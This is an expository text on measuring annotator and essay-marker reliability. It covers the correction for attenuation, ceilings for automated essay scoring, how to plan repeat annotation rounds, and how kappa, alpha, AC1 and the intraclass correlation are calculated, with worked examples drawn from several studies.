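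Noise in either marker's scores lowers the correlation between them. Two markers with identical opinions of every essay would still fall short of 1 if they had good and bad days. Psychologists have long used a formula called the correction for attenuation to work out how strongly the scores would correlate without the noise:

correlation without noise = r12 / √(r11 × r22)

Here r12 is the correlation between the scores Markers 1 and 2 gave. r11 is Marker 1's own reliability, the correlation between their scores and those they would give in an independent second reading, and r22 is the same for Marker 2.

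Cohen then assumes that the markers share one idea of a good essay. If they do, their scores would correlate perfectly without the noise, so the left-hand side is 1 and r12² = r11 × r22. One pair of markers gives one equation with two unknowns, which nobody can solve. A third marker gives three equations with three unknowns:

r12² = r11 × r22

r13² = r11 × r33

r23² = r22 × r33

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels r22 and r33. What remains is r11² = r12² × r13² / r23², or

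r11 = r12 × r13 / r23

Suppose the observed correlations are r12 = 0.70, r13 = 0.60 and r23 = 0.50. Marker 1's reliability is then 0.70 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.70 × 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.58 for Marker 2 and 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.43 for Marker 3. Markers 2 and 3 each correlate better with Marker 1 than with each other, as expected if Marker 1 had the least noise.

The usual shortcut is to judge each marker by their average correlation with the others.

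| | Estimated reliability | Average correlation with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Marker 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Marker 3 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Both columns put the markers in the same order, so the average correlation is good enough for finding the weakest one, but it understates the differences between them. Marker 3 looks better than they are because they are compared with more consistent colleagues, and Marker 1 looks worse for the opposite reason. The inconsistent radiologist in the Colombian chest X-ray study benefited in the same way as Marker 3.

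Cohen tested the method on 15 simulated markers with known true reliabilities from 0.55 to 0.97, each of whom scored 500 essays. Cohen gave every essay a true score and added random error for each marker, with more error for the less reliable ones. Each marker belongs to 91 trios, so Cohen applied the formula to all 91 and averaged the results. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimates matched the true reliabilities to two decimal places. The average correlations, by contrast, put the worst marker at 0.65 instead of 0.55 and the best at 0.85 instead of 0.97. In a single run, a difference of 0.10 in true reliability appeared as a difference of less than 0.05 in average correlation.

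The simulated markers met the assumption by design, so the real data are a tougher test. Thirteen trained markers each scored the same 250 essays from Israel's university entrance test on a scale from 2 to 12. Correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.33 to 0.72 and averaged 0.54. The markers' estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, while their average correlations with the other markers ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. On these estimates, the least consistent marker was much worse than the conventional figure suggests.

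Cohen also estimated each marker's reliability from how well their scores tracked the average of the other twelve, and got almost identical figures. This match gives the earlier estimates only limited support, because both methods assume that the markers share one idea of a good essay, and these markers apparently did not. A principal component analysis, which looks for separate patterns in the correlations, found at least two. One marker seemed to have used different criteria or not followed the instructions, and the other twelve fell into two loose groups after the correction for noise.

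### When markers want different things from an essay

The size and direction of the resulting error depend on how the markers differ. If every pair's noise-free scores correlate at the same value below 1, say 0.90, the formula gives 0.90 times the true reliability. Cohen therefore calls the estimates conservative. In the worked example, Marker 1's estimated reliability is 0.84, and the true value would be 0.93.

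The estimates can also be too high if some pairs of markers differ more than others. Suppose Marker 2 cares mostly about grammar, Marker 3 mostly about argument, and Marker 1 weighs both. Without noise, Marker 1 might correlate at 0.90 with each of the others, while they correlate at only 0.70 with each other. Because Marker 1's priorities lie between those of the other two, the formula multiplies Marker 1's reliability by 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.70, or 1.16, so a true reliability of 0.80 comes out as 0.93. Cohen recommends first checking whether the markers fall into groups and, if they do, estimating reliability within each group.

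A more basic limit is that the method treats whatever a marker does not share with the others as noise. A marker with an unusual but steady opinion of certain essays would repeat every score in a second reading, yet the formula would give that marker a low reliability score. The method therefore can't do the main job of a repeat round, which is to separate steady opinions from noise. It suits a project with a detailed mark scheme and well-trained markers much better than one that asks people what they find offensive.

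Where the assumption is reasonable, not every marker has to score every essay, as long as the project has trios of markers in which each pair has scored some of the same essays. The estimates vary more from sample to sample than average correlations do, because each one comes from multiplying and dividing three uncertain numbers. A few trios in Cohen's simulation gave reliability estimates above 1, which is impossible for a true reliability.

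Cohen also supplies a shortcut for published studies that report only each marker's average correlation with the others:

reliability ≈ 2.249 × the marker's average − 1.254 × the mean of all the averages + 0.049 × their range + 0.001

The most consistent of the 13 markers has an average of 0.61, compared with a mean of 0.54 and a range of 0.16. For this marker the formula gives 0.70, the same as the full calculation. Cohen fitted the formula to groups of 5 to 15 markers and found that 96% of its results fell within 0.01 of the right value, but it relies on the same assumption as the full calculation.

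### How far two noisy markers can agree

The correction for attenuation has a consequence that doesn't require markers to share an idea of a good essay. No correlation can exceed 1, including the one without noise, so

r12 ≤ √(r11 × r22)

The correlation between two raters cannot exceed the square root of the product of their intra-rater reliabilities. If one marker would correlate at 0.80 with their own second reading and another at 0.60, the highest correlation they can reach with each other is √0.48, or 0.69. Better training in the mark scheme could bring them up to that limit, but to exceed it, at least one of them has to become more consistent or the project has to average several readings.

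The inequality also sets a minimum for the markers' reliabilities when the correlation between them is known. If two markers correlate at 0.70, the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.49. Neither reliability can then be below 0.49, because the other cannot exceed 1, and at least one must be 0.70 or higher. High agreement between raters therefore guarantees some self-consistency, though low agreement does not. This minimum puts a figure on Krippendorff's argument for measuring replicability.

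The bound holds for correlations, and only if the raters' errors are unrelated. For kappa it is a rough guide. Two therapists' errors can be linked if they both see a patient on a good or bad day, as the Ashworth figures suggested. An essay doesn't change from day to day, but two markers who read a pile in the same order might both be harsh on whatever follows a brilliant script.

### What marker error means for automated scoring

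Researchers train essay-scoring programs on human marks and judge them by how well they match human marks, so marker error limits how good the programs can appear. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated that limit. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores in which a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. The target score is usually the average of two markers' scores.

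A program that predicted every essay's true score would have a reliability of 1, so its correlation with the target scores could not exceed the square root of their reliability. Suppose half the variance in one marker's scores is error, which makes the single-marker reliability 0.50. Averaging two markers' scores halves the error variance and raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The perfect program would then correlate with the averaged scores at √0.67, or 0.82. A program as noisy as one marker would correlate with them at √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58, while the two markers would correlate with each other at only 0.50.

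Uto showed that weighted kappa is close to the correlation when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, so the ceilings for correlation also apply approximately to weighted kappa. In one simulation with heavy marker error, perfect predictions scored 0.80 against an estimated ceiling of 0.81, while agreement between the two simulated markers was 0.48. Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public essay collections. ASAP has eight essay questions, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and cohesion.

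| Average weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human markers with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Ceiling for a program as noisy as one marker | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Ceiling for a perfect program | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Standard program based on the BERT language model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger specialised program | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The specialised programs in the table easily exceed the agreement between two humans, which researchers have often mistakenly treated as the best a program could do. They do so partly because they are compared with an average, which has less error than either marker's own score. The comparison with the ceilings is approximate, because Uto took the programs' results from studies that had built the target scores or divided the essays somewhat differently. Even so, the programs seem to be at least as accurate as a single marker, with room left to improve.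 The same ceilings apply to a language model that marks essays.

Uto attributes errors in marks to fatigue, misunderstandings and carelessness. But the calculation uses one score from each of two markers, so it also counts differences in severity and settled opinion as error. If markers share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, averaging doesn't remove it, and Uto notes that the true ceiling for an ideal program would then be lower than the estimate. A program trained on the biased marks could learn the bias, which would raise its score without making its marks fairer.

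Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, objects to averaging markers' scores. No mark scheme can cover everything a student might write, so markers have to use their own judgement, and some of their disagreements are legitimate. Two essays can have the same average even if the markers agreed on one and differed widely on the other. Gaudeau proposes training programs on each marker's separate scores. By the reasoning above, a program that imitated one marker perfectly would correlate with that marker's scores at no more than the square root of the marker's own reliability. To estimate that reliability, the marker would have to mark some of the essays again, because Cohen's formula would count the marker's individual opinions, which the program is meant to learn, as noise.

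## Planning a round of repeat annotation

Organisers who want to keep annotators' individual opinions, as Gaudeau proposes for essay markers, have to ask some annotators to label the same items twice. They must decide which items to repeat, how many, how long to wait, whom to ask and under what conditions. Three researchers studying hate speech labels made all of these choices and published enough detail for others to judge them.

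For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 native German speakers fluent in English through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform that lets researchers invite the same people back. Each person labelled 96 readers' comments from the Fox News website as hateful or not, half in the original English and half in German translation. Two weeks later the researchers reopened the task to the same people, who completed it two to eight weeks after their first attempt. Half of the comments switched language in the second round, so the researchers could also test whether people judge abuse differently in a second language.

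Of the 30 annotators, 28 finished both rounds. The researchers hid four clear-cut comments in each round as attention checks and analysed only the 22 people who got every check right. On average, these annotators repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, while two different annotators chose the same label 64.2% of the time.

Individual annotators agreed with themselves between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. The lowest figure is odd because random answers would match about half the time, so this annotator must have reversed most of their own answers. The researchers shuffled the order of the two answer options, so the annotator could have mixed them up, but this annotator had passed all the attention checks. The researchers offer no explanation.

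The majority label, the one that most annotators chose for a comment, was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of comments. Individual changes of mind partly cancel out when 22 people vote, so majority labels would probably change more often in a dataset with only three votes per item.

### Which items to repeat

Repeating a random sample of the dataset shows how consistent annotators are on the dataset as a whole. Repeating only disputed items understates that consistency, because annotators tend to be inconsistent with themselves on the same items that they dispute with each other. In the hate speech data, the correlation across comments between intra-rater and inter-rater agreement was 0.62.

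Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later they asked the annotators to score 250 of the texts again. In 220 of these, one annotator's first score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. The other 30 were controls on which the annotators had differed little or moderately. Two of the three annotators took part, and their second scores correlated with their first at only 0.58 and 0.42. Their scores changed more on texts where the original disagreement was larger, while most scores for the controls changed by no more than 25 points.

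Suppose annotators in a similar project repeat their label for 55% of disputed items and 90% of the others. If 220 of the 1,000 items are disputed, the overall rate is 0.22 × 55 + 0.78 × 90, or 82%. A repeat round of 220 disputed items and 30 others would give 59%, because most of its items are disputed. To examine the disputed items closely and still estimate the overall rate, organisers can draw a random sample from each group and weight each result by that group's share of the 1,000 items.

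Selecting disputed items also distorts the comparison between annotators. On the 250 Estonian texts, the first-round scores of different annotators were weakly correlated at best. In the second round, the two returning annotators' scores correlated at 0.68, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Most of these texts were selected because one annotator's first score was far from the others, and some of those scores were presumably slips. People rarely make the same slip twice, so the scores would have moved closer together even if the annotators had not converged on a shared standard.

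### How many repeats

If the repeats are independent, an agreement rate p measured on n repeats has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 repeated items and 75% agreement, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or about 12 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many repeats.

| Independent repeats | Margin at 75% agreement | Margin at 90% agreement |
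|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±17 points | ±12 points |
| 50 | ±12 points | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±6 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| 800 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

The first row uses real data from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated how alike two language model responses were in form, in meaning and overall, on five-point scales. The researchers collected only 24 repeat judgements on each scale, of which 16 to 19 were identical to the first. The average change was small, at 0.21 to 0.33 points, and they concluded that the annotators were highly stable. But the data are also compatible with annotators who repeat their exact score only half the time.

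When a laboratory moves from glass slides to digital images, its pathologists do a task related to repeat annotation. They read the same cases in both forms and compare their diagnoses. The College of American Pathologists recommends at least 60 cases that reflect the range and difficulty of routine work, according to *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline*. The same review found that 68% of studies in its field, the examination of cells, used fewer than 60 cases, and one used five. Sixty cases are enough if agreement is expected to be around 95%, because the margin of error is then about 5 points. For hate speech, the margin would be about 11 points.

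The formula understates the margin of error when each annotator supplies dozens of repeats, because some annotators are more consistent than others. The 22 annotators in the hate speech study produced about 2,100 pairs of labels, for which the formula gives a margin of only ±1.9 points. Leaving out the one annotator who scored 20.0% would raise the average from 74.5% to 77.1%, a larger change than that margin. The annotators' individual rates had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Dividing this by √22 gives a standard error of 3.3 points and a margin of about ±6.6, which is what the formula would give for about 170 independent pairs.

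A bootstrap handles this without a special formula. The analyst draws 22 annotators at random from the 22, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst includes all of the repeats from each annotator drawn and calculates the group's average agreement. After doing this several thousand times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Unlike the range from the formula, this one widens when annotators differ from each other.

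Labels also cluster by item, since a confusing comment affects everyone who labels it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had each of 25 annotators label 30 dialogues before and after a larger job, and resampled the texts in 10,000 bootstrap rounds. This accounts for chance variation in which texts were sampled, but not in which annotators were hired. To generalise to other texts and other annotators, an analyst can resample both together. With only two or three annotators, resampling them means little, and it is better to report each person's figure separately, as Gailit and colleagues did.

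Adding annotators usually helps more than adding items, because people differ in how consistent they are. Most of the 15.7-point spread in the hate speech study reflects real differences between people, since equally consistent annotators would have differed by only about 4.5 points by chance. If the 22 annotators had each repeated twice as many comments, the margin would have shrunk only from ±6.6 to about ±6.4 points. With 44 annotators each repeating half as many comments, it would have been about ±4.8 points for the same total work as in the original study. The exception is a project that needs a reliable figure for each annotator, perhaps to decide whom to retrain. The table then applies to each person separately, and 50 repeats per person is a bare minimum.

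### How long to wait

As in clinical studies, the interval between rounds must be long enough for the raters' memory to fade. The raters' views must also stay the same over that interval, whereas in clinical studies the patients must. *We need more replication research*, an article on research methods, adds that the effects of practice should fade as well.

Memory can substantially raise measured intra-rater agreement. Suppose annotators would repeat 75% of their labels on judgement alone, but remember and copy their earlier answer for 40% of the items. Their measured agreement is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%, so measured disagreement falls from 25% to 15%.

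NLP papers that include repeats usually collect them in the same session, which makes annotators look more consistent than they are, even if they don't consciously remember their first labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran point to priming, the tendency of a recent response to influence the next one. The annotator is also in the same mood and the same room, and is probably about as tired. In the first section's sum, part of the occasion noise lasts for a whole afternoon and part changes from one item to the next. Subtracting two ratings from the same afternoon removes the part that lasts, so the result is weak evidence of how the annotator would label the item on another day.

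In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of the interval between rounds on a task that involved linking the characters in Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. They compared annotators' links with the same annotators' earlier links using the F-score, which is 100% when the two sets are identical. It was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month. Agreement stayed high because the guidelines were detailed, but the shortfall from 100% roughly tripled between one week and a month. Li and colleagues do not state how many annotators or sentences these figures come from.

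Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The same workers rated 180 of the terms twice, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The second rating differed in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and it differed more often after longer intervals. Workers changed their ratings more often for single words than for phrases, but the changes were slightly larger for phrases.

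These results don't justify the two-week wait that later researchers based on them. Li and colleagues' annotators were still becoming less consistent between two weeks and a month, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad's intervals were only days long. The hate speech study is better evidence, since agreement showed no further decline between two and eight weeks. But that comparison used only 22 people with one interval each, and those who came back promptly may differ from those who took two months. Randomly assigning annotators to short and long intervals would be a fairer test.

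Evidence from psychology also gives some support for a two-week interval. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, cites research in which scores taken two weeks apart were about as consistent as scores taken two months apart. For single questions, which are closer to single labels, consistency fell almost steadily as the interval grew from one day to four weeks, but stayed between 0.63 and 0.70. Pathologists call the interval a washout period, and *Validation of digital microscopy* reports periods from a few days to many months.

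Two weeks is therefore a sensible minimum, though memory may still affect labels after that. Striking or unusual texts need a longer gap. Texts about current events may also need a maximum gap, because news between the rounds can change annotators' opinions. Some of the hate speech comments, for example, were about Black Lives Matter and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Since annotators return on different days, organisers should record the actual gap for each person.

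### Who repeats the work, and under what conditions

The annotators in the repeat round should be a representative sample of those who did the main round. Bringing back only the experts would overstate a mixed group's intra-rater reliability. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study, psychologists and communication specialists had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 with their own earlier labels, compared with 0.39 for the adolescents, parents and teachers.

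The instructions, scale and software should stay the same, and annotators should not see their earlier answers, but the order of the items should change. One of Gailit and colleagues' annotators reported that after several subjective texts in a row they began to look for signs of objectivity, and probably scored the next texts lower than they otherwise would have. If both rounds use the same order, the preceding texts affect the scores in the same way twice, and the annotator looks more consistent than they are.

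Researchers have made repeated items look less familiar in several ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* swapped the order of the two responses, and *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* describes showing the pathologist each image at a different angle after more than 14 days. Such changes are safe only if they don't affect the judgement. The hate speech study took a bigger risk by translating some comments, but this seems to have done no harm, since annotators repeated their label for 76.9% of the comments that changed language and 72.3% of those that did not. The 72.3% figure is the better guide for an ordinary repeat round.

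Repeats also lengthen the job. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra time makes annotators more likely to become careless or distracted, or to let their standards slip, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the task. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran kept each round under half an hour.

### Signs that a repeat round has gone wrong

Drop-out is the most visible failure. The hate speech researchers kept 28 of their 30 annotators, which is unusually good. In the four-task experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 of the 30 people who began completed everything. Of the 71 clinicians who signed up to judge images of the cervix for *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, 38 finished both rounds, which were six weeks apart. Organisers who need 20 people at the end should therefore recruit about 40.

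Losing annotators between rounds matters more if the careless ones leave, because those who remain will look more consistent than the original group. The first-round labels can help to check this. In *Intra-Tumour Heterogeneity Is One of the Main Sources of Inter-Observer Variation*, 23 pathologists scored breast tumours in the first round and 14 returned for the second. The first-round ICC for those 14 alone was 0.66, close to the 0.63 for all 23, which suggests that the 14 were typical, at least in how well they agreed with each other.

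A change in the guidelines, or in how annotators understand them, is harder to spot. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written to show adolescents under pressure. They labelled 30 dialogues, attended a session that answered their questions, labelled about 174 more, and then relabelled the first 30 from scratch. Their average alpha with their own earlier labels was only 0.44, though this was higher than the alpha between annotators, which was 0.32 before and 0.33 after.

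Some of that inconsistency probably came from learning. Annotators used the technique "Labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "Liking" 25% less often, and the most common change was from "Liking" to "Labeling". A language model also identified techniques slightly better when shown 30 examples from the second round than when shown 30 from the first. It scored 0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the majority labels that the same 25 people had given in the main job. A researcher who treated every change as noise could have penalised annotators for improving.

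Occasion noise changes labels in both directions, so in a random sample of items about as many should change from "offensive" to "not offensive" as the reverse. If 80 out of 100 changes go the same way, the annotators have probably adopted a new standard. The simplest protection against this is to finish all training and clarification before the first round and to keep a dated copy of the guidelines.

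The third failure is that annotators recognise items from the first round, though they may not remember the labels they gave. After four months, both of Gailit and colleagues' returning annotators recognised some texts, including a news story about a house fire and a forum post full of video game jargon, but neither remembered their scores. The researchers learned this by interviewing them afterwards. Any project can ask the same question at the end of the second round, then compare agreement on recognised and unrecognised items. Annotation speed is a poor substitute for asking, because Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators were about 11% faster the second time even though they changed many of their labels.

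### When there is only one annotator

Some projects have only one expert annotator, so they cannot report agreement between annotators. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes a project in which Pizzorno alone annotated household inventories from medieval Marseille, written in a mixture of Latin and Occitan. Pizzorno corrected a computer's grammatical analysis of 1,804 sentences in nine batches. The same passage never appeared twice, but the inventories are so formulaic that identical strings of words turned up in different batches weeks or months apart, which served as an unplanned repeat round.

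Pizzorno found 64 such strings, which gave 286 pairs of decisions about individual words. The part of speech matched in 99.3% of pairs, the type of dependency relation in 99.65%, and the head (the word that each word depends on) in all of them. Only two strings received different analyses. In one, *quoquina* was labelled once as a noun and once as an adverb. Allowing one or two words to differ roughly doubled the number of pairs, and agreement stayed above 99%.

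Pizzorno calls these figures an upper bound, because stock phrases are the easiest material to treat consistently. The method may have raised them further. From the second batch on, Pizzorno corrected the output of a model trained on the earlier corrections, so the software could suggest Pizzorno's own previous answer. Pizzorno kept no record to consult, but this is still weaker than a repeat round in which annotators can't see their first ratings. Other projects can also look for accidental repeats, such as form letters or reposted comments, but they should check how their software presented the second copy.

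In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Cohen's kappa for where the segments began was between 0.47 and 0.73 across the myths, but for the functions it was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had devised the functions, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. A lone annotator should therefore repeat a sample of each kind of decision the project requires, especially the most interpretive, and report agreement separately for each kind.

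## Calculating both coefficients from the same data

If two annotators each label the same items twice, they produce four columns of labels, and the same formulas give both kinds of reliability. To calculate intra-rater reliability, a researcher only has to rearrange the data so that one rater's rounds take the place of different raters, as the statistician Kilem Gwet explains in AgreeStat's *Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data*.

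The organiser still has to choose which columns to compare. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of a technique assessing the length* of a large back muscle, physiotherapists measured each participant twice. The researchers used both readings to calculate each therapist's consistency but only the first readings to compare therapists. Using only the first readings is safer if raters may have learned something between rounds. Otherwise, averaging all four comparisons between two annotators uses more of the data. A single calculation on all four columns measures neither kind of reliability because it mixes them. For each item, two of the six pairs of labels come from the same person and four come from different people.

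The right coefficient depends on the scale. Kappa suits unordered labels, weighted kappa suits ordered ones, and the ICC suits numerical scores. Alpha works for all three and also allows missing ratings and more than two columns.

### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two complete columns of labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items with the same label in both columns. For chance agreement, the analyst multiplies each label's share of the first column by its share of the second and adds up the products.

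Gwet's *Intrarater Reliability* (2008) applies this to a medical student who examined 100 people twice for lung abnormalities. The student found abnormalities both times in 74 people and neither time in 15, so observed agreement is 0.89. The student reported abnormalities in 75 people on the first occasion and 84 on the second. Chance agreement is therefore 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.67, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.33, or 0.67.

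Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels given to the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between labels paired without regard to item. The analyst chooses a distance measure that suits the scale of the labels.

| Scale | Distance between two values |
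|---|---|
| Unordered labels | 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ |
| Ordered labels | The number of ratings from one value to the other, counting half of those at each end, squared |
| Scores with equal steps | The difference, squared |
| Scores with a true zero | The difference divided by the sum, squared |

Alpha is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators and unordered labels, although James describes it that way. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each column's own label shares, while alpha pools the columns. Alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa, which also pools them. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only by a correction for small samples when no labels are missing.

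The difference matters in a repeat round if the annotator's standard has shifted. Suppose an annotator labels 70 of 100 comments offensive in the first round and 30 in the second, changing 40 labels from offensive to not offensive. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.42, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.42) / 0.58, or 0.31. Another annotator labels 50 comments offensive in each round and also changes 40 labels, 20 each way. This annotator's kappa is 0.20, while alpha is 0.20 for both annotators. Alpha is the better choice for one person's two rounds because kappa is higher for the annotator whose standard shifted.

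Ordered labels need a measure that gives credit for near misses. In another of Gwet's examples, adapted from real data, a radiologist judged 100 chest X-rays twice on a four-step scale from "No" to "Definite". The two readings matched exactly for 57 films, which gives a kappa of 0.37. But 31 of the 43 mismatches differed by a single step, and weighted kappa, which weights each mismatch by the square of its size, is 0.63. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted, alpha-like coefficients for many annotation tasks, though they warn that the values are harder to interpret.

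Pooling several annotators' repeats into one kappa can make random labels look consistent. Suppose one annotator randomly labels 80% of comments offensive and another randomly labels 20% offensive. Each will match their own earlier label 68% of the time by chance. Half of the pooled labels are offensive, so chance agreement appears to be 50% and kappa is 0.36. Calculated separately for each annotator, kappa is 0. Gwet avoids this problem by calculating observed and chance agreement for each rater, then averaging each across raters.

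### How much of a disagreement is noise

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments in two rounds, and the labels "offensive" and "not offensive" are equally common. Each annotator repeats 80% of their own labels, and the two agree on 70% of comments. Abercrombie and colleagues found similar figures. Chance agreement is 0.50, so each annotator's intra-rater kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and the inter-rater kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

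The correction for attenuation, explained above for essay markers, removes the effect of noise. The analyst divides the kappa between annotators by the square root of the product of their own kappas:

0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.67

This estimates the kappa between the annotators' settled labels, the ones they would give if they never slipped. It corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.67, so their settled labels would match on about 83 of the 100 comments.

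A direct count gives the same answer and also sorts the 30 disagreements by cause. An annotator's two labels for a comment differ when the annotator slips in exactly one round, which happens 20% of the time. Two annotators whose settled labels match also differ 20% of the time, when exactly one of them slips. Over 83 comments, that produces about 17 disagreements. On the 17 comments where the settled labels differ, the recorded labels also differ unless exactly one annotator slips, so 80% of them, or about 13, are disagreements. Noise therefore causes slightly more than half of the 30 disagreements.

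The same 70% agreement between annotators can have quite different causes, depending on how consistent each of them is.

| Each annotator repeats | Settled labels match on | Disagreements from settled differences | Disagreements from slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of their labels | 70% of comments | 30 | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 83% | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 90% | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 70% | 100% | 0 | 30 |

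If annotators give every item the same label the second time, all the disagreement between them comes from consistent differences in how they label. If they repeat only 70% of their labels, all of it could be noise, and two people with identical opinions could produce the same data. Researchers who report only agreement between annotators can't distinguish these cases.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent of one another and equally likely in both directions and on every comment. It also assumes that the two labels are equally common. Real annotation violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

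Memory is probably the most damaging violation because it makes annotators' inconsistency look like settled differences of opinion. In the previous section's example, annotators who would repeat 75% of their labels on judgement alone repeated 85% because they remembered some answers. If they agreed with each other on 70 of 100 comments, we would attribute 7.5 of the 30 disagreements to settled differences using the true figure, but about 18 using the inflated one.

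Ambiguous comments distort the split less. Suppose both annotators label 60 clear comments consistently but effectively toss a coin on the other 40. Each would repeat 60 + 20 labels, or 80%. If their settled labels differ on 10 of the clear comments, they agree on 50 + 20, or 70%. Both percentages are the same as before, but noise now causes 20 of the disagreements and settled differences cause 10, instead of about 17 and 13.

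Unequal label frequencies affect only the last step, converting kappa to percent agreement. The corrected kappa of 0.67 still applies to the settled labels, but it no longer corresponds to 83% agreement. If 10% of the annotators' settled labels are "offensive", a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on 94% of comments.

The estimate's precision also depends on the sample size. With 100 repeats, the margin of error on 80% self-agreement is about 8 points. If the true figure were 88%, the settled labels would match on 76% of comments, and if it were 72%, they would match on 95%. The estimate can even exceed 100% if annotators agree with each other more than with themselves. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because something other than the annotator changed between rounds, as the patients may have in the Ashworth studies.

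### When one label is rare

Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. The annotators above slip on about 11% of comments, which produces 80% self-agreement. The next table keeps that rate fixed and changes only the share of comments whose settled label is "offensive". AC1 is Gwet's alternative to kappa.

| Settled share of offensive comments | Annotator repeats own label | Kappa | AC1 |
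|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The cause is the estimate of chance agreement, which is high when most labels are "not offensive". That leaves a smaller range between chance and perfect agreement, so each disagreement lowers the coefficient more. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) warned computational linguists about this effect and about the effect of raters using the labels in different proportions, both of which they thought the field had largely neglected.

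Gwet considers the low values spurious, arguing in the handbook chapter that Cohen calculated chance agreement as if every rating were random, when raters guess on only some items. AC1 has the same form as kappa but, with two labels, calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of one label. This value gets smaller as a label becomes rarer. For the medical student, AC1 is 0.84, kappa is 0.67 and raw agreement is 0.89.

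The table gives a reason to be wary of that remedy, though. When 10% of comments have "offensive" as their settled label, an annotator with an 11% slip rate will mark about 19% as offensive, and more than half of those marks are slips. The annotator repeats an "offensive" label only 47% of the time and a "not offensive" label 88% of the time. These labels would be a poor way to collect offensive comments, and the kappa of 0.35 reflects this better than the AC1 of 0.71. But the low kappa doesn't show that the annotator is careless, and comparing it with a kappa from a balanced dataset would be unfair. The clearest report gives the repeat rate for each label, or prints the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate what they need.

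### The intraclass correlation for scores

Numerical scores allow a fuller breakdown. If the four parts of a rating in the first section's sum are independent, the variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances. Suppose the total variance is 1.00:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Items | 0.50 |
| Severity | 0.10 |
| Settled views of items | 0.15 |
| Occasion noise | 0.25 |

An ICC is the share of the variance that two ratings have in common. Two raters who score the same item share only the item, so

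inter-rater ICC = items / (items + severity + settled views + noise) = 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50

One rater who scores the same item twice brings the same severity and the same view of it both times. Across the whole pool of raters,

pooled intra-rater ICC = (items + severity + settled views) / (items + severity + settled views + noise) = 0.75 / 1.00 = 0.75

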